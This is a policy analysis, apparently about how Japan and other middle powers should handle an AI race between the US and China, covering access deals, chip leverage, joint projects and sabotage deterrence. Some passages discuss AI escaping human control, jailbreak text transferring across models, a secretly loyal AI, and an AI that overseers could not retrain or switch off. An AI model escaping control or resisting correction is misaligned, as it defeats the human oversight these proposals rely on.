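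However, a country can't escape most of these dangers by staying neutral. If an American developer lost control of a superintelligence, neutral countries would suffer along with allies, and a war between superpowers would probably reach them too. The paper argues convincingly that middle powers are in danger, but less convincingly that alliances are the reason. Whether Japan allies with a superpower mainly affects how a victorious United States or China would treat it.

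The bleakest part of the argument also depends on the leader's advantage continuing to grow. Suppose AI capability doubles every six months and a rival is six months behind. The rival is half as capable as the leader now and still will be in ten years. Its position gets worse only if progress accelerates. If each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, the fourth and fifth together take about 5.5 months, so by the end of the fifth, a rival six months behind is less than a quarter as capable as the leader. If the doublings slow down, the rival gradually closes the gap.

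Automated AI research could well cause this kind of acceleration. But the calculation also assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader, and Chinese developers have so far learned a great deal from American ones. If that continues, the leader may never be far enough ahead to ignore its allies. The paper states that it can't forecast slower progress in detail, but it expects middle powers to lose influence even then. If American companies automated much of the Japanese economy, for example, Japan would have less to bargain with.

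The United States provided some evidence in June of how a patron behaves under pressure. It restricted access for its allies along with everyone else, explained little, and let American organisations back in first. It also reversed the decision within three weeks, but it still needed its allies for many things then, and in the paper's scenario it would no longer need them.

*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Chatham House, 2026) is more positive about alliances. One of the four possible strategies it recommends is to align fully with a superpower in return for access, security and lower costs. Its example is the United Arab Emirates, which used its money, energy and location to get American data centres and models. It advises countries that do this to put the terms in writing, including the conditions under which either side may suspend them. Japan had only a promise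 between finance ministers, which did not cover what happened ten days later.

### Bargaining for guaranteed access

Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI might change the world, has published a plan for reducing the risk of relying on America. It expects American companies to build superintelligence, and advises countries such as Japan, Britain and South Korea not to try to catch up. Instead, it says, they should use America's need for their help against China to insist on access to AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, and similar access for their armed forces.

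The plan's economic reasoning is fairly hopeful. AI produces most of its value in combination with other things, such as factories, skilled workers and trusted brands, and most of these are outside the United States. If several AI companies compete on price, much of the profit should go to factory owners. Japan would then do well, as long as it could keep buying the models.

Forethought suggests several ways to secure that access. Countries could host data centres for American companies, buy large stakes in them or use their models so widely that cutting off the supply would be expensive. These methods give the companies a reason to keep serving foreigners. But in June Anthropic wanted to keep serving foreigners and the US government ordered it to stop. A data centre in Osaka wouldn't have helped, because the order covered foreign nationals wherever they were, and Anthropic would still have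 had to obey American law. SoftBank Group is a large investor in OpenAI, yet OpenAI coordinated with the US government before giving Japanese banks its cybersecurity model.

The plan therefore relies on threatening the US government itself. Forethought argues that middle powers should be willing to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead if Washington refuses access, but concedes that this is far outside what politicians currently discuss.

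Japan would find it especially hard to make this threat believable. It depends on American forces for its defence, and in January 2026 China banned exports of goods with military uses to Japan's armed forces after a dispute about Taiwan. A Japanese government that changed sides over access to AI would give up much more than it could gain. A milder alternative is for Japanese companies to use Chinese open-weight models, which requires no diplomatic agreement and limits how much Japan would lose if the United States cut off its access to American AI.

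Later in the plan, allies would get kill switches for American data centres, so that they could destroy the centres if the United States broke its promise. The switches would let allies punish the United States even after it had superintelligence, when it might no longer need foreign chips. Without that threat, its promise would be worth little. But the United States would have to give foreigners the power to destroy its most valuable machines, and a false alarm or a stolen code could trigger the switches.

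As a fallback, Forethought wants the superintelligence to refuse any order to attack middle powers or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still grow far richer than everyone else. Forethought acknowledges that the promise would be binding only if Americans could not retrain, switch off or replace the system, which would mean permanently handing political and military power to an AI. Allies would also have to verify this, a task Forethought compares to working out who would win a civil war. Its smaller suggestions are more realistic. Allies could ask to see the rules that govern the US government's AI systems, and press for military AI that obeys international law, while they still have some influence.

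### Staying neutral

A country that doesn't trust either superpower might prefer to deal with both. Leicht (2025) thinks whether it can do so depends on what the superpowers are trying to win (*In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, AI Frontiers).

If the superpowers treat AI as a weapon, they will keep their best models for a few trusted partners. Middle powers will then have to choose a side, make themselves hard to replace and prove that they can keep secrets. If the superpowers treat AI more like oil, they will want to sell it, and any country with enough income can buy from both. Leicht thinks this would be the most stable arrangement.

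The hardest case for a middle power is when the two superpowers disagree about sharing their AI. The United States might restrict its models to protect its lead, while China gives its models away to win customers and friends. A middle power would then have to decide whether to pay for the best AI and accept American conditions, or use cheaper and slightly worse Chinese models. It could regret choosing the Chinese models if the American ones suddenly became essential for defence.

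Leicht wrote this in July 2025, and it describes 2026 rather well. China's best models are mostly open-weight, and the United States has restricted some of its own. But it has also allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China. Leicht identifies three things that could make the superpowers more or less restrictive: how useful AI is in war, how far the best models are ahead of those available to everyone, and how scarce American chips remain. The hacking abilities of Mythos 5 are a reason to expect more restrictions.

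Chatham House recommends a version of neutrality that it calls hedging, and uses Japan as an example. A country that hedges buys from several foreign suppliers, makes sure it can switch between them, and builds its own systems only where independence is essential. This requires skilled staff and strict purchasing rules, because a government can become locked in to one supplier's data formats without noticing. Hedging may also make every supplier suspicious.

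Japan is good at the technical side of hedging, but its banks' two suppliers of advanced cybersecurity models, OpenAI and Anthropic, both have to follow the US government's orders. When one supplier shut down in June, Katayama responded by speeding up tests with the other. Having a second supplier protects Japan if a company fails or raises its prices, but not if the US government changes its policy. Chatham House thinks hedging suits countries, including Japan, that face no immediate threat to their existence that would push them towards a superpower. Japan's reliance on the American military makes its inclusion questionable. A Japanese ministry could run a Chinese model on its own computers, but it would have trouble justifying that to the Pentagon.

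### Pooling resources

Countries that can't afford a frontier project alone might be able to afford one together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to organise this. Leicht has also moved towards this idea, and in an interview introduced by Reed he suggests that a group of allied democracies build frontier models themselves, for about $500 billion over four years.

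That would be about 80 times as much as Japan has promised Noetra. At $125 billion a year, it would still be less than Alphabet alone planned to invest in 2026. A group that included Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and most of Europe could raise the money, but it would have to agree on who hosted the data centres, who chose the goals and who could use the results. It would also have to buy most of its chips from Nvidia, with the US government's permission.

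Existing joint efforts are much smaller. The European Union's original €20 billion plan for shared computing centres came to about 5% of the $500 billion announced for Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme, according to a Chatham House paper. The paper argues that the EU is unlikely to become a leader in frontier AI and that the benefit of sharing is mostly defensive, because a superpower finds it harder to isolate or bully one member of a group. Sharing works best among countries that trust one another, face the same threats and can make members keep their promises.

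Japan has begun to look for partners. It set up a regular dialogue on AI with India in April 2026. At a summit in early July, Prime Ministers Sanae Takaichi and Narendra Modi agreed to cooperate more closely on data centres and semiconductors. In June, Japanese and French officials held their first high-level AI talks in Paris, with SoftBank and Sakana AI present, and discussed working with developing countries. The South China Morning Post links these talks to fears about relying on foreign AI after the American order. The dialogue with India began two months before the order, so the order can't have been the original reason for it.

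So far these are conversations, with no shared budget, computer or model. They could still be useful without becoming a frontier project. Japan, India and France could test foreign models together or adapt the same open-weight model for their civil servants. They could also agree to ask the United States for the same terms, which would make it harder for Washington to offer each a slightly worse deal.

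### What chip factories buy from Japan

Chatham House's remaining strategy is to specialise in something the superpowers can't do without. The institute warns countries not to sell such assets, and considers Google's 2014 purchase of the British company DeepMind a serious loss for Britain. Japan seems to have reached the same conclusion about chip materials. In 2024 a state-backed fund bought JSR, one of the main Japanese producers of these materials.

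A chip begins as a thin disc of very pure silicon called a wafer. A machine coats it with photoresist, a liquid that changes when light hits it. A lithography machine then shines a pattern onto the coating, another step washes away the parts that the light has changed (or the parts it hasn't), and other machines etch the exposed surface or add new layers. An advanced chip goes through this cycle dozens of times. Japan's position differs a lot from one step to the next:

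| Product | Japan's position |
|---|---|
| Machines that coat wafers and develop the pattern | About 96% |
| Photoresist | Estimates range from about half to more than 90% |
| Silicon wafers | Probably a little over half |
| Older (deep ultraviolet) lithography machines | Nikon competes with the Dutch company ASML, which is much bigger |
| Newest (extreme ultraviolet, or EUV) lithography machines | None; ASML makes them all |

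These market shares are rough. *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026), an unsigned online analysis, gives the 96% figure and says that Japan supplies more than 90% of photoresists and wafers. *The Geography of Compute*, a blog post, puts Japan's share of photoresist at roughly half. The two figures may differ because Japan's share is higher for the photoresists used in the most advanced chips than for photoresist in general. The 90% figure looks too high for wafers, because the two big Japanese producers, Shin-Etsu and Sumco, together have only about half of the world market.

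Tokyo Electron makes nearly all of the coating machines, including those that work alongside ASML's EUV machines. Japan makes no EUV machines, but a factory can't easily use one without Japanese equipment.

No single country controls the whole chipmaking process. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* uses a database of chip inputs to show how strongly the United States and six partners, including Japan, together dominate their supply. This helps Washington against Beijing, but it is less useful to a partner that wants to pressure Washington, because American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research make many of the other machines.

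### Japan's export controls

When the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, it also stopped American companies from selling China many of the machines for making them. The restrictions would have achieved little if Chinese factories could have bought similar machines from Japan and the Netherlands, so Washington pressed both countries to join in. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* lists both among the countries that still control key points in the supply chain.

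Japan's export controls took effect in July 2023 and covered 23 kinds of equipment for making advanced chips. Eleven were for depositing thin layers of material, four for lithography, three for etching, three for cleaning, one for heat treatment and one for inspection. The list left out photoresist and most older equipment. Exporters needed a licence for each sale to most countries, but could use a simpler procedure for about 40 friendly ones. The government didn't name China, though it was plainly the main target.

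Chinese factories reacted to the export controls by buying older chipmaking machines in large numbers. In early 2024 China accounted for almost half of sales at Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest chip equipment maker. The controls made it harder for China to produce the best chips, but for a time they also made the company more dependent on Chinese customers.

Japan extended its export control list in September 2024 to include certain electron microscopes for examining chips, technology for a new type of transistor, and quantum computers. In December the United States claimed the power to block sales of many foreign-made chipmaking machines to China if they contained American technology. It exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had controls of their own.

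These events show that Japan has something the United States needs, but the United States decided how to use it. The same is true of the Dutch, who have lost billions of dollars in sales to China, according to Bond University. *Challenges to Chokepoints*, an essay on this strategy, points out that nobody has tested how far middle powers can use such positions to influence the leading powers. *The Limits of Leverage* warns of a large gap between having leverage and using it well.

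### Could the superpowers replace Japan?

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* names Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea as important suppliers, but not Japan. Its claim that superpowers could replace such countries within a few years applies equally to Japan.

Japan has tried something like this once. In July 2019, during a dispute with South Korea about forced labour in the Second World War, it tightened controls on exports to South Korea of three chipmaking materials. South Korean companies soon found other sources of one of them, hydrogen fluoride, and imports of it from Japan fell by more than 80% in two years. Photoresist was much harder to replace, and South Korea was still buying most of it from Japanese companies when Japan lifted the controls in 2023. South Korea's chip factories never had to stop. This fits a warning in Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and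 Risk* that such leverage may be "a depreciating asset", which a country can use only once before its customers look elsewhere.

China is a better test, since it is a superpower with a strong reason to hurry. In 2023 less than 1% of its lithography machines were Chinese, according to UTS (2023), an Australian university. ORF Middle East, a think tank, concludes from China's efforts that sustained investment can get around a blocked supply. Bond University says the Chinese alternatives are still years behind.

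China has found substitutes that work, but they are not as good as the originals. It has used older lithography machines to make chips the machines were not designed to make, including the weaker and scarcer ones in Huawei's data centres. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, which produced the right kind of light but had not yet made a working chip. The government hoped for chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more likely. ASML took nearly two decades to get from a prototype to commercial production.

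The World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty* (2026) argues that no amount of money can recreate decades of accumulated learning. Each supplier's improvements also prompt improvements by the others, so by the time anyone has copied today's machines, the rest of the industry will have moved on. This is a good reason to think that catching up is slow, but it doesn't show that it is impossible. A state that only wants enough chips for its AI project can also tolerate higher costs than a company can.

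The United States would find it easier than China to replace Japanese chipmaking products. It already makes many of the machines, and some Japanese companies have plants on American soil, which the government could order to keep working. But it has never had to replace Japan's most specialised products, and an American factory would need many months to test a new photoresist before using it on expensive chips. The United States could plausibly make crude substitutes within a handful of years, but good ones would probably take longer. China would likely need a decade or more to replace the most difficult products.

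Even a delay of a few years might matter, because the paper forecasts AI progress so fast that a few months could decide who wins. If new AI computing capacity keeps doubling every nine months, a superpower that could get no more chips would have only about a quarter of the compute it had expected after a year and a half. The faster AI develops, the further a delay of two or three years would set a superpower back, so the paper probably underestimates the suppliers' leverage. However, a superpower would keep all the chips it already had, and very capable AI might help it design the missing machines more quickly.

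Withholding materials would also create pressure faster than withholding machines. A factory can run for years on machines it has already bought, as long as it can get spare parts, but it uses up photoresist every day, and photoresist goes bad after some months in storage.

The greater difficulty is that Japan would hurt its friends first. Most American AI chips come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, so Japan would have to cut off Taiwan to affect the United States. Doing so would also stop production of the Nvidia chips that Noetra is waiting for. Washington could respond by withholding chips and models, or by raising doubts about its promise to defend Japan. A Japanese government would be very unlikely to risk all this to regain access to Fable 5.

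Japan could use its position more quietly, by asking for something in return for the controls it already enforces on Washington's behalf. The United States exempted Japan from the equipment rule of December 2024 because Japan had suitable controls of its own. Japan could seek a similar exemption from controls on AI models for approved Japanese users who meet American security standards, and a few weeks' notice before any suspension. The United States would give up very little by agreeing, and the notice would give Japanese banks time to switch to another model.

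## Whether several AI projects are safer than one

In most race models, extra competitors make everyone less careful, which is a reason to have only one AI project in the world. However, a single project would have no rivals to expose its mistakes, and the people in charge of it could become more powerful than any government. Whether Japan and Europe should build frontier AI themselves, join an American project or stay out depends partly on which danger is worse.

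### A single power at the top

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Bostrom (2005) uses "singleton" to mean a world with a single decision-maker at the highest level, where that decision-maker can stop any threat to its own supremacy. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist. Even a moral code might count if everyone followed and enforced it.

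Bostrom's main argument for a singleton is that it could solve problems that independent states can't. For example, it could forbid an arms race. It could also change the rules of a slower competition, in which the fastest-growing groups could push out the rest even if nobody wants that outcome.

The danger of a singleton, a single power governing the whole world, is that everyone would depend on the same government. When one country is badly governed today, its people can leave, its neighbours can overtake it, and its reformers can copy more successful countries. Under a singleton there would be no other countries, and good enough surveillance might keep a bad singleton in power forever. Bostrom thinks a singleton will probably form eventually.

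This is a good argument for a well-run singleton, but it doesn't show that the winner of an AI race would create one. The winner would be whoever developed AI fastest, and speed has little to do with governing well. The world also doesn't need a single project to avoid a race. Several companies that all obey the same enforced safety rules are under one authority on safety, and they can still compete on everything else.

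Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, explains how an AI project could become a singleton without anyone planning it. The developers have to decide whom their AI obeys, and the obvious choice is the project's board. If the AI then improves itself to superintelligence within months, the board controls something stronger than any army. A private company is less likely to reach that point, because its government would probably take it over first. MacAskill and Hadshar therefore prefer that several democratic governments share control, so that the others could object if one became authoritarian.

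### Do rival projects catch each other's mistakes?

Rivals sometimes find each other's mistakes. Amazon, which also develops AI models, found a way around Anthropic's safeguards. This led to the American order of June 2026, and Anthropic had a new filter ready within three weeks.

More projects also mean more chances for something to go wrong. Suppose each project has a 5% chance of building an AI that tries to escape human control. With one project the risk is 5%, and with three independent projects it is 14%. But if each project has a 50% chance of noticing and stopping another's escape attempt, the risk with three falls to just under 4%. With these invented numbers, three projects are safer than one whenever each has at least a 42% chance of stopping another's failure. If racing doubles each project's risk to 10%, each needs at least a 59% chance for the three to be safer than a single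 project with a 5% risk.

In practice, the projects wouldn't be independent. Developers read the same papers, hire one another's staff and train on similar data, and some build directly on a rival's model, as Sakana does with Nvidia's. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 paper in which Andy Zou and colleagues found that text designed to break the safeguards of small open models often worked on models from OpenAI and Google too. If all the projects share a flaw, none is likely to notice it, so having more projects adds little protection.

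Several AI systems can also cause harm together even when each does what its owner intended. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon used software to price a biology book called *The Making of a Fly*. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other seller's, and the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first seller's. Either program would have been harmless with an ordinary competitor, but together they raised both prices by about 27% each round, until the book cost more than $23 million.

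Military systems could interact in the same way, with much worse results than an overpriced book. Rendall and colleagues point out that automated warfare leaves less time to think in a crisis, and that a weaker state might be tempted to let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. They also warn that competition favours AI systems that gather power, so a system that starts out safe may not stay safe if it has to compete with unsafe ones.

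Merging the projects would solve only part of this problem, because one developer can run millions of copies of a model, and those copies can interact badly with one another. The developer would at least be able to see what all the copies were doing and switch them off. But they would all have the same weaknesses, so an attack that worked on one would probably work on the rest.

### One Western project or several

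Hadshar and Tom Davidson weighed these arguments in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They think it is very unclear whether merging the West's projects would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it would be bad, mostly because of the power it would give whoever ran the merged project.

A merger would stop American companies from racing one another, but Hadshar and Davidson don't think this would help as much as it seems. The government could regulate the companies instead, and competition gives them some reason to examine one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

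Merging the West's AI projects could help or hurt it in the race with China. Pooling the West's AI chips in one project would probably speed up its work, and a bigger lead would leave more time to be careful. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal the American model, or blockading Taiwan. The merged project might also be slow and bureaucratic. If Congress had funded it to beat China, its managers would find it politically difficult to pause when a pause would be most useful.

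A merger's effect on the risk of theft is similarly unclear. One project has fewer systems to secure and more money to secure them, but it is also a more valuable target. Hadshar and Davidson expect a merger to help more against criminals and weaker states than against China, which has the skill to break in and would have more reason to try.

Their view therefore depends mostly on the risk that a single project would concentrate power. Such a project could keep its best AI to itself, since no competitor would force it to sell. It would work closely with the US government, so fewer independent organisations could resist a coup. Its staff could also more easily build an AI secretly loyal to one person, because few outsiders would know enough to find out.

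The government could limit a single project to training basic models and testing their safety, while private companies adapted and sold those models. Hadshar and Davidson like this idea, but they ask what would stop the project from ignoring its limits once it was powerful enough. A government could drop these limits more easily than a company could get rid of its competitors.

Hadshar and Davidson's least convincing claim is that it is "pretty feasible" to regulate a race among Western companies. They made it in December 2024, and a month later President Trump revoked the main American order on AI safety. However, the same government would also run or oversee a merged project, and they acknowledge that a good version of either arrangement would need a competent US government. They also put the chance of disaster from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many researchers do, and acknowledge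 that a higher figure might change their answer.

### A joint project with Japan as a founder

MacAskill proposes solving the problem of power differently, by putting several governments in charge of a single project. His model is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites.

The United States could have built that network alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Hadshar, explains that the United States chose to share because it wanted to win friends in the Cold War and needed other countries to accept ground stations. In 1964 it signed an interim agreement with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. The network reached every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing.

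Japan had a small but useful part in this. The United States had insisted on including Japan, Canada and Australia as a counterweight to the Europeans, who negotiated as a group. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, but needed another 12.5 percentage points for important decisions. If there was no agreement after 60 days, it needed only 8.5 points for some of these, including decisions on budgets and launches. Japan, Canada and Australia had exactly 8.5% between them, so they could help the Americans outvote Europe, but only if all three agreed.

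The members renegotiated the deal a few years later. In 1970 Japan and Australia proposed a compromise that became the basis of the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40%.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies this model to AI. MacAskill proposes nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip industry. France, where Mistral is based, would not be a founder but could buy a share later. Companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic would do the work under contract, and their training runs would be perhaps three to ten times larger than they could otherwise afford.

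The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would share 15%, or a little under 2% each if they split it equally. The US could make most decisions alone, but major ones, such as when to release a model and what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

The second condition would protect Japan. Until other countries bought voting shares, the United States would have 52 of the founders' 67 percentage points, or 78% of the votes, assuming that shares set aside for non-members carry no votes. It could therefore meet the first condition alone, but it would need five of the eight other founders to meet the second. The draft treaty at the end of the proposal requires only two-thirds of the votes, so Japan and the other allies would have no veto at the start. MacAskill expects many of his details to be wrong,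 and this one would be easy to fix if Japanese negotiators noticed it.

The founders would also have technical protections. Each would hold part of an encrypted model that nobody could unlock unless six of the nine agreed. Each would also have kill switches for the data centres, and half of those centres would be outside the United States.

In return, members would need permission to train any model using more than 10²⁷ calculations. This would hardly affect Japan's present plans. If Noetra's 27,500 chips ran at 40% of their maximum speed, they would need roughly four to nine months to reach that limit. Sakana's attempt to make AI improve itself could stay far below the limit, although it is closer to what the treaty is meant to control.

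The comparison with Intelsat is weakest on renegotiation. The United States agreed to renegotiate because it wanted control early on and expected its lead in satellites to shrink anyway. If AI begins to improve itself, the American lead may grow, and the United States might not need its partners by the time of the new talks. The founders' locks and switches would then have to do what bargaining did in 1970, and nobody has tried to hold a superpower to an agreement this way.

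The plan would also speed up AI development, which MacAskill accepts in exchange for a bigger lead and the ability to pause. Aschenbrenner makes the same argument for a "healthy lead", but with one government instead of nine. The extra governments make it more likely that somebody will insist on using the lead for safety, but they don't make the project look less threatening to China. MacAskill would invite China to join later, and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make this easier.

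*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes a simpler way to share control. Foreign governments and citizens would buy shares in American AI companies, so they would gain if those companies succeeded and have less reason to compete with them. Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. He also points out that an Intelsat for AI wouldn't stop anyone from starting a rival project, as the Soviet Union did with its own satellite organisation, unless a separate agreement banned such projects.

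SoftBank Group's investment in OpenAI is already close to this, but owning shares doesn't guarantee access to a company's models. Bostrom accepts that governments might restrict sales and that rival states might therefore build their own AI even if they owned shares.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

If the superpowers won't share a project, they might still prevent each other from winning the race. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), and Hendrycks and Khoja defend it against critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

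If China learned that an American project was close to superintelligence, it would have a reason to stop the project, perhaps by corrupting the training run or damaging the data centre. The Americans might be able to dominate China if they succeeded, and if they lost control of the system, it might destroy China along with everyone else. If the Americans expected sabotage, they would have less reason to try to build superintelligence. The United States can threaten Chinese projects in the same way. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

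For this to work, each side has to know what the other is building, recognise when it has become too dangerous, and be able to stop it without starting a larger war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* lists measures that would help: clear rules for escalation, openness about data centres, and building them away from cities. Hendrycks directs the center, so this list comes from the plan's supporters.

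Critics have focused on how each side would recognise the danger. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, because everyone knows when a nuclear attack has happened. AI has no equivalent moment, and a government could add chips and enlarge its training runs a little at a time. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of superintelligence, also concludes that the plan doesn't yet have the clear red line and credible threat that deterrence needs.

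Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, breaks the argument into three steps and estimates how likely each is. The estimates appear in Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*:

| Step | Probability, if the earlier steps hold |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the US has superintelligence | about 70% |
| China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months | about 60% |
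| The US backs down instead of risking a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying these estimates gives about 25%. The result is sensitive to small changes. It would be 39% if every estimate were ten points higher and 15% if every one were ten points lower. Delaney also worked on Wildeford's article, so the two critiques aren't independent.

The reasons behind the numbers are more useful. China might not attack if it thought it could copy American models quickly enough, or if it feared retaliation. The United States might keep training in underground data centres, or assume that China was bluffing. But Delaney thinks an unclear red line can still deter. Russia is more careful because it doesn't know exactly what its aircraft would have to do before NATO shot one down. China could also start with small cyberattacks, which would show how worried it was and leave time to negotiate.

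Deterrence conflicts with the advice to protect AI models from theft, because a company that leaves itself open to Chinese sabotage will probably also be easier to steal from. *Against racing to AGI* warns that the more secure projects become against hackers and saboteurs, the more deterrence depends on missiles, which makes it dangerously unstable. Delaney notes that someone who wanted MAIM to work should therefore oppose the highest level of cybersecurity for AI companies. But Hadshar and Davidson are counting on strong security to make several projects safe.

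A middle power would struggle to sabotage rival AI projects. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to do so because it can't compete. Japan can't compete either, but it relies on American nuclear weapons to discourage retaliation, while Russia has its own. Japan would be very unlikely to attack a data centre belonging to the United States, which protects Japan, and attacking a Chinese one could draw both Japan and the United States into a war. Japan could help the United States monitor Chinese projects, but withholding chip materials would be too slow to stop a project that was close to success.

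A joint AI project could make Japan a more likely target for sabotage. MacAskill's proposed project would put half its data centres outside the United States, presumably including some in Japan. If China decided to sabotage the project, it might prefer to start with the data centres in Japan, especially if it thought the United States would react less strongly than to an attack on its own territory.

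### Three ways for a race to go wrong

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, an October 2026 paper by Rendall and colleagues, considers what could happen if nobody stops the race. A country that races could lose to its rival or start a war, or everyone could lose control of the AI. The first two dangers are familiar from older arms races.

War could start by mistake. Governments can count missiles from satellite photographs, but they can't easily measure how good an AI system is or what it would do in a battle, so two states might both expect to win. Even an unfounded fear that AI could find and destroy a country's nuclear submarines might make its leaders quick to fire in a crisis.

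Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a state would deliberately attack to stop a rival's AI project, as MAIM requires. They think leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over a rival's computer research. They expect this would change if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. It may already be changing, since the Chinese Communist Party's journal *Qiushi* warned of an intelligence explosion a month after their paper appeared.

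People who think several projects are more dangerous than one worry that the least careful developer will determine whether humanity loses control of AI. If ten projects consider building a risky system and nine decide against it, the tenth can still build it. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects working on AGI in 37 countries, several of them led by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of these projects had no chance of reaching the frontier, but cheaper training could eventually let more of them reach it.

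Rendall and colleagues mention proposals for a single worldwide project, but say these face some of the same obstacles as the failed plans for international control of atomic energy. They are more hopeful about sharing safety research. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. A country that discovers how to make AI safe has the same reason to tell its rivals.

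This idea is easier to carry out than the others, but it works only if the rivals use what they learn. A lock on a missile barely hinders its owner in wartime, whereas some AI safety measures slow development, and a developer in a close race may skip them to avoid falling behind.

### What these arguments imply for a third national project

Most of these writers don't discuss whether Japan or Europe should start a frontier project, but their arguments suggest quite different advice:

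| Approach | What Japan or Europe should do | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Keep several independent projects | Consider building one, as a check on the Americans | Governments can stop projects in different countries from racing |
| Joint project | Join, and train frontier models only with permission | The US keeps its promises after the project succeeds |
| Open investment | Buy shares in American companies | The US respects foreign shareholders' rights |
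| Deterrence | Stay clearly behind the frontier, or risk sabotage | Rivals can see a dangerous project and stop it |
| Shared safety research | Work on safety and publish the results | Frontier developers use them |

Hadshar and Davidson's reasons for wanting several projects seem to support a third national project, in Japan or Europe. It would be a better check than a fourth American company because it would answer to a different government, so an American president couldn't take it over along with the rest. But it would also be harder to restrain, because Hadshar and Davidson rely on regulation to prevent a race among Western projects, and American regulators have no authority in Japan or Europe.

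Such a project would also have to be close to the frontier to be much of a check. A model two years behind couldn't protect Japan from a superintelligence, and its developers might not understand the newest systems well enough to find their flaws. Testers who can examine the American models could find flaws without a frontier model of their own. They would cost far less than a frontier project and add nothing to the race, but they would depend on the US government for access, which it withdrew from foreigners in June.

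Deterrence is another reason for caution. If the United States and China managed to hold each other back, a third project that carried on would eventually catch up, and both countries would then have a reason to threaten it. Noetra is currently too far behind to worry either of them.

MacAskill suggests that a third project could be useful even if it were never finished, because America's allies could threaten to build an "Airbus for AGI" if the United States refused to share control. European governments considered a similar threat over satellites in the 1960s but gave up because their technology wasn't good enough. Japan and Europe are in much the same position in AI, although they now supply machines and materials that the Americans need. The threat could also backfire by convincing China that it faced two Western projects.

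On balance, the safety case for a third frontier project is weak. The project would add pressure to the race immediately, but it would be useful as a check only if it caught up, and nobody outside the United States and China is close to doing that. Guaranteed access for foreign testers, or a real veto in a joint project, would give Japan and Europe more influence over safety for less money.

### Disputes about facts and disputes about values

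People who agree about every probability can still disagree about how many projects there should be, because they may disagree about how bad each outcome would be, which no experiment can settle. Suppose merging the Western projects would cut the chance of losing control of AI from 10% to 8%, but raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 3% to 6%. Someone who thinks the dictatorship would be half as bad as losing control should support the merger, and someone who thinks the two are equally bad should oppose it.

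Deterrence involves similar judgements. The case for Delaney's preferred outcome depends partly on how a future shared with China compares with one dominated by the United States. If a joint slowdown raised the chance of safe AI from 50% to 70%, it would be better unless the US-dominated future were more than 1.4 times as good as the shared one. This calculation leaves out the risk that the threats used to bring about the slowdown lead to nuclear war, a risk some people would refuse to accept even at a very low probability.

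Other disagreements are about facts. Hadshar and Davidson think China would speed up if the West merged its projects, and Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage can be made stable. Both are predictions about how governments would behave in a situation that has never occurred, and it may be too late to change course by the time anyone knows whether they were right.

To learn more about how well rival projects check each other, researchers could collect attacks and dangerous behaviour found in one developer's models. They could then measure how often the same problems appear in other developers' models and how often another developer finds them first. If American, Chinese and Japanese models mostly fail in the same ways, the argument that several projects protect against accidents is much weaker, though having several projects could still prevent one group from taking power.

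## Which countries an agreement to slow AI would need

People who propose slowing AI development usually hear the objection that if the United States and China stopped, someone else would carry on. Two detailed plans are meant to answer this objection. One starts with the superpowers and then brings in everyone else, while the other starts with countries like Japan, which would try to force the superpowers to join.

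### Who would carry on?

The objection that other countries would catch up is strongest when only one country pauses. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China also paused but no other country did, they think the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

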